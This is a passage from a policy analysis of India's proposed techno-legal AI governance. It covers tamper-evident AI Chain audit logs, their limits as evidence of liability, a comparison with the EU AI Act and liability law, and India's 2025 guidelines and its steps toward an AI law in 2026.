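The user would have a different identifier for each service. A shopkeeper might be 7F3A to her lender and Q91C to her insurer, so the two companies could not match their records by comparing identifiers. The volunteers point out that Aadhaar's Virtual ID already lets people present a revocable substitute for their real number. If a court or regulator needed more than the receipt contains, selective disclosure would let the holder of a digital credential prove one fact and withhold the rest. For example, a customer can prove she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

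The log needs protection from its own operator, who might want to remove an embarrassing receipt. The volunteers rely on Merkle trees for this. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different hash. The log operator hashes every receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. The operator then publishes the root.

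Suppose a log has eight receipts and an auditor wants to check that receipt 3 is among them.

1. The auditor hashes receipt 3.
2. The log supplies the hash of receipt 4. The auditor hashes the two together, which gives the hash for receipts 3 and 4.
3. The log supplies the combined hash for receipts 1 and 2. The auditor hashes this with the previous result, which covers receipts 1 to 4.
4. The log supplies the combined hash for receipts 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the two halves together and compares the answer with the published root.

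If the answer matches, receipt 3 was in the log. The log had to supply three hashes because it holds 8 = 2³ receipts. In general, a log of 2ᵏ receipts needs to supply k hashes, so each extra hash doubles the number of receipts it can cover. Proving that one receipt is in a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 hashes, and a log of just over a billion (2³⁰) would need 30. At 32 bytes each, a common size, 20 hashes come to 640 bytes, and the auditor never has to see the other receipts.

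This takes very little computation and makes quiet tampering hard. A related proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. But neither proof can reveal an event that the operator never logged, or show that a receipt was true when the operator signed it. If a lender's software records the wrong model version, the Merkle tree will preserve the mistake. The evidence makes it hard to dispute that a certain key signed a certain receipt and that the receipt has not changed, but Subodh Sharma's word for it, "indisputable", is too strong.

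### The comparison with web certificates

The volunteers' best precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects web browsing. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. A careless or hacked authority could issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, who could then impersonate the bank. The logs, which use Merkle trees, let the bank search for certificates it never requested. According to iSPIRT, Chrome and Apple have required logging for certificates issued since 2018.

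So append-only logs can work at very large scale with little trouble for the public. The precedent is weaker on enforcement. Browsers can enforce the logging rule because they stand between the website and its visitors. If a certificate lacks evidence of logging, the browser can refuse the connection and show a warning, and the site loses most of its traffic. An authority that wants to sell certificates to public websites therefore has little choice but to log them.

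AI Chain has no equivalent gatekeeper. A lender can run a credit model without issuing a receipt, and its refusal will still reach the shopkeeper's phone. Subodh Sharma concedes in his post that entities outside the chain "can ignore the guardrails", although the volunteers write that under AI Chain "accountability can't be avoided" because every use of a model would generate a log entry. He would leave oversight to light audits by a self-regulatory organisation, which can discipline its members but has little power over a company that never joined.

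The Reserve Bank of India, for instance, could act as a gatekeeper by making logging a condition of a lending licence. The service that releases keys to a clean room could also refuse them to a model that does not issue receipts, but this would work only while the lender needed data held by someone else. Either arrangement would be closer to the browser's role than anything in the volunteers' posts, though the first relies on a traditional licensing power.

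An outsider is also less likely to notice what is missing. A bank knows which certificates it ordered and can search a public log for any it did not, but a shopkeeper does not know how many models assessed her application, so she would not know which receipts to look for.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose the shopkeeper from the earlier loan example applies to a new lender. Her bank sends a file that leaves out six months of takings. The lender runs it through a scoring model bought from a developer. The model treats the missing months as months without income, and the lender turns her down. The bank blames the model, the developer blames the file, and the lender blames both.

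If all three companies take part in AI Chain, the record can settle some of this quickly. It can show that the lender ran version 4 of the model at 10:14 on 3 March, which version of the bank's data it used, and which datasets the developer trained the model on. The lender then cannot claim that it used version 5, which handles gaps better, and removing even that argument helps in a country with slow courts.

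But the receipt does not contain the takings, the score or the refusal, because the volunteers exclude inputs and outputs to protect privacy. The lender would have to keep them separately, and it is also the most likely defendant. Adding a hash of the input file and the result to each receipt would help, because a court could then check whether the lender had handed over the originals.

| Issue | What the record can show | What a court must still decide |
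|---|---|---|
| Causation | Which model and data versions to test again | Whether a complete file would have led to a loan |
| Fault | Which company supplied the data, built the model and ran it | Whether any of them acted carelessly |
| Standard of care | Which steps the companies logged | Which checks a reasonable lender would have made |
| Remedy | Which contracts the companies had signed | Whether the law gives the shopkeeper a claim, and what she lost |

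The record helps most with causation. An expert could run version 4 again with the missing months restored and see whether the score crosses the lender's threshold. Subodh Sharma lists such near-exact reproduction among AI Chain's promises, but it works only if someone has kept the model and the file. Even a clear result might not decide the case, because the lender could say that a loan officer would have refused her anyway over an unpaid debt.

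A log can do even less to settle the standard of care. A reasonable lender might telephone an applicant whose takings vanish for half a year, or that might cost too much for small loans. A judge or regulator has to decide, and the decision depends on what society expects of lenders. The log could show that nobody telephoned her, but only if its designers had set it to record calls.

The volunteers accept much of this. In the second set of iSPIRT FAQs, Raj Shekhar writes that techno-legal approaches on their own "may not be suited to directly assign liability" for AI harms. He expects the record to help auditors, courts and regulators reconstruct what happened, and he thinks this traceability could encourage good behaviour. Subodh Sharma adds that the chain cannot confirm that content is true and does not establish whether a model is biased or safe. In the loan case, a perfect log would record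 the lower scores a model gave women shopkeepers, but somebody would still have to test the model for discrimination.

AI Chain looks more useful between companies that have agreed to work together. On the iSPIRT blog, the volunteers Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada give the example of three drug companies that pool their trial data in a clean room. Auditors could use AI Chain to check compliance and resolve disputes. All the companies have signed electronic contracts, and a dispute may well depend on something the log contains, such as which dataset went into a training run. Dadhich and colleagues make a similar distinction in their submission. They want contracts to govern liability between businesses, and explanations and a grievance procedure for consumers.

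The shopkeeper is on the consumer side, and Shekhar does not list her among the people who would use the record. The Centre for Internet & Society, which mentions AI credit scoring as a source of wrongful exclusion, asked for governance to include rights and redress as well as responsibilities and liabilities. For AI Chain, this could mean giving the shopkeeper a right to receive her own receipt and to make the lender produce the file behind it.

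### Which of Matthan's objections survive?

The redesign addresses his complaint that consent managers cannot do the job, since the operators of AI systems would issue the receipts instead. It also keeps the consent artefact closer to its original purpose. His point about identity still partly holds, because someone must check that the holder of a signing key is the company it claims to be. A self-regulatory organisation could do this fairly easily for registered companies, but checking every developer who adapts a downloaded model would be much harder. CIS also points out that one person or body can play several roles. A government department may supply the data, build the system and use it, so a court could not tell from the department's identity alone in which role it went wrong.

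Sharma observed that the pipes have no access to the content they carry, and this now creates a trade-off. AI Chain keeps content out of the log, which protects privacy but makes the record weaker evidence of harm. A receipt that proved more about the shopkeeper's refused loan would also reveal more about the shopkeeper.

Matthan welcomed the subcommittee's view that incident reports should aim to prevent future harm and not to find fault, because companies share more when they have less to fear. He did not spell out that a log built to establish liability gives them the opposite incentive, so they may record as little as the rules allow.

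The volunteers have answered the privacy objection least well. Service-specific identifiers make it harder for companies to combine their records, but a liability chain has to connect events across several companies, and when a person is harmed, an investigator must be able to connect those events to her. That means an official can order someone to make the same connection for a bad reason. Even without any content, an official could learn a great deal from metadata, such as a list of the times at which a person used a debt adviser, a fertility clinic and a legal aid service.

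The volunteers reply that secure tracking creates "a modelable, measurable, manageable state" and not a surveillance state. This is unlikely to reassure anyone who shares Matthan's worry. They admit that people in power could misuse the records by bypassing access checks, and they propose strong cryptography to detect and prevent unauthorised access. That would help against a hacker or a dishonest employee, but it would do little against a government that authorises its own access.

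Subodh Sharma's answer is better. He says access must come with legal safeguards and oversight. He cites the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, which requires intrusions to be proportionate and serve a legitimate aim, and he mentions limits on what data may be used for and how long it may be kept. Time limits are hard to apply to a log that nobody can erase, although the log could hold only hashes, and the underlying details could be deleted. The safeguards also need courts and officials, which the volunteers consider too scarce, and the DPDP Act lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

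A safer design would leave individuals out of the chain. Companies would have permanent public identities, but the shopkeeper would have only a receipt number from her lender, and the lender would hold the file connecting that number to her. She could still bring a complaint, and an official trying to follow her across services would have to approach each company separately. Subodh Sharma's post instead proposes linking each person's ID to their data and their consent artefact, and it does not specify that the ID would be different for each service.

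## How does the approach compare with the EU's, and which way is India going?

iSPIRT's volunteers present their approach as the opposite of Europe's. Vats, Mithal and Engineer, writing for iSPIRT, call it "regulation for AI" and contrast it with the "regulation of AI" that they find in the EU and the United States. Under regulation for AI, a regulator would set standards for models and also supply an environment that takes care of much of the compliance work. A start-up would then have a light but reliable path to meeting the standards. Regulation of AI, as the volunteers describe it, lists what models must not be or do, sorts them into risk classes and makes them pass the tests for their class. They liken this to drug approval, in which a company with a promising compound may run out of money, or fail to find enough suitable patients, before it finishes its clinical trials.

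Drug approval is an awkward comparison for the volunteers because trials, though expensive, are how doctors find out that a promising drug is useless or dangerous. The volunteers also don't hold strictly to the contrast. In the same post, they want to borrow the EU's risk categories, with penalties and compensation that rise with the risk, so that Indian models will meet international standards and sell abroad.

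The slogan comes from the volunteers, not Sharma. His own complaints about Europe, that consent is meaningless and fines come late, date from 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

### What EU law already requires

The complaint about lateness does not fit the EU's AI Act, because most of its duties apply before anyone uses the system. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI software unregulated. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that score borrowers or screen job applicants and many that form part of a medical device. Developers of these systems must check the training data for gaps and bias, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and include automatic logging. A lender in the EU will therefore need a credit model that keeps logs, whereas AI Chain relies on companies choosing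 to join.

The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, adds a duty of data protection by design. An organisation must build in safeguards such as pseudonymisation both when it plans the processing and when it carries it out. So European law also calls for building rules into technology. But it generally leaves each organisation to build or buy its own safeguards, and the volunteers have a good argument for sharing them. In another post for iSPIRT, Raj Shekhar argues that safeguards in shared infrastructure would make responsible development affordable for small firms. Without them, he argues, the rising cost of safety favours firms that can pay for it.

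Europe is also moving towards shared infrastructure in health. The European Health Data Space Regulation will require researchers and companies to analyse health data inside secure processing environments. Most of its rules on reusing records apply from March 2029. Patients may opt out, and nobody may use the data to set a person's insurance terms, but DEPA for AI training guarantees neither protection.

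In the second set of iSPIRT FAQs, Shekhar criticises "command-and-control" regulation, which lists risks and remedies in advance, and favours outcome-based duties instead. His example is Musical AI, whose platform restricts the training of music models to licensed works and links each output to the original artist or song. But the AI Act also mostly sets outcomes. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards.

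His criticism applies better to the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a dangerous use isn't on the list, the strict duties don't apply to it until the Commission adds it. Vats and her co-authors also complained that the EU had left its risk classification undefined. They were partly right, since the Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

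The Act takes effect in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of their training data.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's powers to enforce those duties.
- **High-risk systems:** the 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

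The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. iSPIRT's scheme has no equivalent powers because it covers only developers who need somebody else's data.

### One tumour model, two regimes

Suppose the start-up from the earlier example wants to sell the tumour model it trained on scans from four hospitals. In the EU the model would count as medical device software, and an independent body would normally have to approve it, based on documents and test results the start-up submits. As adopted, the AI Act adds its own requirements to this review from August 2027 at the earliest.

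In India, DEPA would protect the scans during training, but its controls largely end when the start-up takes the model away. The start-up would still need certification, because India separately licenses diagnostic software as a medical device. The Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines also call for bias audits and independent ethics review. So even India would use both regulation for AI and regulation of AI, at least for this product.

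| Question | EU law | DEPA for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves compliance? | The developer, with documents and test results | The clean room, by attesting to the program it is running |
| What does the proof cover? | Data quality, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale | Approved code, signed terms and the privacy limit |
| Who enforces? | Assessment bodies and public authorities | The service that releases the keys, and a self-regulatory organisation |
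| What can an injured patient do? | Complain to an authority or claim compensation | Nothing under DEPA itself, though Indian consumer law may help |

Attestation gives stronger evidence than an EU assessment but about a narrower set of facts, so the two catch different failures. Suppose nearly all the scans came from adults and the model misses tumours in children. Attestation would still succeed, because the clean room ran the program the hospitals had approved. A competent EU assessor should ask whether the training data resemble the patients. But if the start-up altered the program to keep copies of the scans, an assessor reading its documents might never find out, whereas attestation would expose the change.

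The regimes differ most in what they offer someone who has already suffered harm. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defective model does not have to show that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for unlawful use of their data. India's DPDP Act gives them no such right, and its penalties go to the government.

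The refused shopkeeper would have better prospects in Europe too, although the directive does not cover purely financial losses like hers. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *One year on from SCHUFA and MEITY* describes an EU court ruling that a credit information agency must give a customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". AI Chain would record which model the lender ran, but it would not require the lender to explain the refusal.

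### What binding duties cost

The main argument for binding duties is that companies keep voluntary promises selectively. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* cites a 2024 assessment by MIT Technology Review of the pledges that AI companies made to the White House. The companies had expanded watermarking and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but had done badly on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent and environmental damage. One review cannot show what a law would have achieved, but the companies did badly in areas where they gain little by keeping their promises.

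Some evidence also supports the cost objection. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of the price in total. According to a study for the Commission, a firm without a quality-management system might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large manufacturer probably has such a system already, but a start-up with one product might be unable to afford it.

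European leaders have accepted part of this objection. ORF Middle East reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for less red tape while announcing €200 billion of investment in AI. Her remarks and the proposed postponement show political pressure, but nobody can measure well how much useful AI the Act prevents until the high-risk duties have been in force for some time. The volunteers' cheaper alternative is equally hard to assess, because no hospital network has yet paid for one.

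### The November 2025 guidelines

India at first chose the lighter approach. In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to turn the January draft into final guidance. Its members included Sharad Sharma, who had also sat on the subcommittee that prepared the draft, and Rahul Matthan, who had attacked the draft's passage on liability in his column.

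The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) concluded that India needed no separate AI law "at this stage". Regulators would apply existing statutes, such as those on consumer and data protection, and Parliament could amend them where they left gaps. The committee wanted companies to adopt voluntary commitments and advised regulators against licences and mandatory approvals unless these proved necessary. It said some voluntary measures might later become compulsory.

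The committee endorsed techno-legal regulation more cautiously than the iSPIRT volunteers, whose first FAQs had called it "the only practicable and scalable way to regulate AI effectively". It recommended such measures where they would "buttress" existing policy, had a clear legal objective and would benefit many people, and it preferred that they be tested first. In his preface, Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, described a techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures, but in the committee's summary, techno-legal tools supported the voluntary measures.

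The committee acknowledged that the privacy technology in DEPA for AI training can make a model perform worse, and that the design has only "a limited role" in governing what happens after training. It wanted officials to examine these trade-offs before adopting the system, and it called for bias audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation alongside it. This assessment was fair, and it is more significant because Sharma sat on the committee.

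In its section on liability, the committee recommended graded liability, which would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it had taken. The section leaves out the subcommittee's idea of permanent identities and tracked activities. Matthan may have influenced the change, but the government had also received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft.

iSPIRT's influence on the Guidelines is easier to document. The committee put the phrase "digital architecture enforces what law requires" in quotation marks and listed the volunteers' first FAQs among its references. The volunteers had written "architecture enforces what law requires" two months earlier. Sharma's two appointments gave him a direct say as well, though they don't reveal which passages he shaped. Matthan had long favoured building rules into technology, and the references include an essay of his too. The seven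 general principles came from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India.

iSPIRT's contact with the government continued. In December 2025 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office held a roundtable with iSPIRT on techno-legal regulation, and the office's white paper on the subject followed in January 2026. This sequence shows that iSPIRT had access, but does not establish that it wrote or changed the white paper. The evidence is stronger for the later *DEPA for AI Training Handbook*, which iSPIRT helped to prepare.

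Critics thought the Guidelines were too weak to matter. Sinha, in *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing*, argued that they did little beyond letting the government say it had a framework before its AI summit in February 2026. That month, the government acknowledged in an official explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", and it listed new AI laws among the long-term steps.

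### From guidelines towards a law

On 11 June 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law specifically for AI. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* (2026), a column for privacy professionals, he reasoned that the world had changed greatly since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000.

Krishnan, his ministry's top civil servant, expressed a similar view in July. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported his view that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that new risks might require dedicated legislation. On 9 July, Krishnan said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting, according to IAPP's August column. As recently as December 2025, the government had preferred to rely on existing statutes.

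On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that it would concentrate on safety, including the risk from deepfakes. Vaishnaw said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks. "We have to bring a techno-legal solution", he added. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework.

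The minister used the same phrase as Sharma, but this is weak evidence that Sharma influenced the plan. The term had already appeared in the government's Guidelines and the Adviser's white paper, so Vaishnaw could have picked it up from either. He also did not say which technology he had in mind, and the term could cover measures as different as a requirement to label deepfakes and a clean room for medical data.

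On 23 October Vaishnaw repeated that AI's risks now warranted a law and said consultation would begin within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper has not appeared, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. The government has promised a techno-legal framework but has not yet published the duties that the technology would enforce.

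A dedicated law would be consistent with Sharma's techno-legal approach, since it would supply the legal part, which is largely missing for AI. A statute could make AI Chain's receipts compulsory for lenders, or make a self-regulatory organisation answer to a public regulator. It could also follow the EU in requiring documents and assessments, in which case iSPIRT's systems might become just one way to produce that evidence.

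### Rules that bind the state

In *From Guidelines to Law*, Jeet Pattanaik (2026) proposes that Indian law combine the two approaches by building on the country's digital public infrastructure, borrowing the EU's risk-based design and holding the state to the same standard as business. He begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system called Samagra Vedika had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Officials in the state of Telangana accepted the result, and thousands of families who lost benefits had to prove that they were poor enough to receive them.

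Better infrastructure might have prevented that mistake, since a reliable identity number distinguishes two men with similar names, but it would not have made an official look at the case again. A consent manager would probably not have helped either, because the DPDP Act lets the state use existing records to decide on benefits without asking for new consent.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a public body will have to assess such a system's effect on people's rights before using it, and someone who loses a benefit will be able to ask for an explanation. This is the strongest part of Pattanaik's case for borrowing from Europe, because the volunteers' proposals deal mainly with companies, and the state is often the more powerful party.

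He also objects to how India makes its current rules. In February 2026 the ministry required labels on deepfakes, which Pattanaik calls India's first binding rules specific to AI. But a single ministry issued them under the Information Technology Act, without a vote in Parliament, and it could withdraw them just as easily. In March 2024 it told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after protests from industry. A techno-legal system would have the same problem, because engineers can change the code that enforces a rule almost as fast as a ministry can change the rule, and the people it affects may not notice.

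Binding law can fail too. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters, partly by using a risk-scoring system, even though European data protection law applied to it throughout. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, after the scandal had brought down the government. Sharma complains about this kind of delay, and it supports his view that duties need something to enforce them when a decision is made. In the case of the widow in Hyderabad, the system could be built so that it cannot stop a family's rations until a named official has checked the match and sent her the reason.
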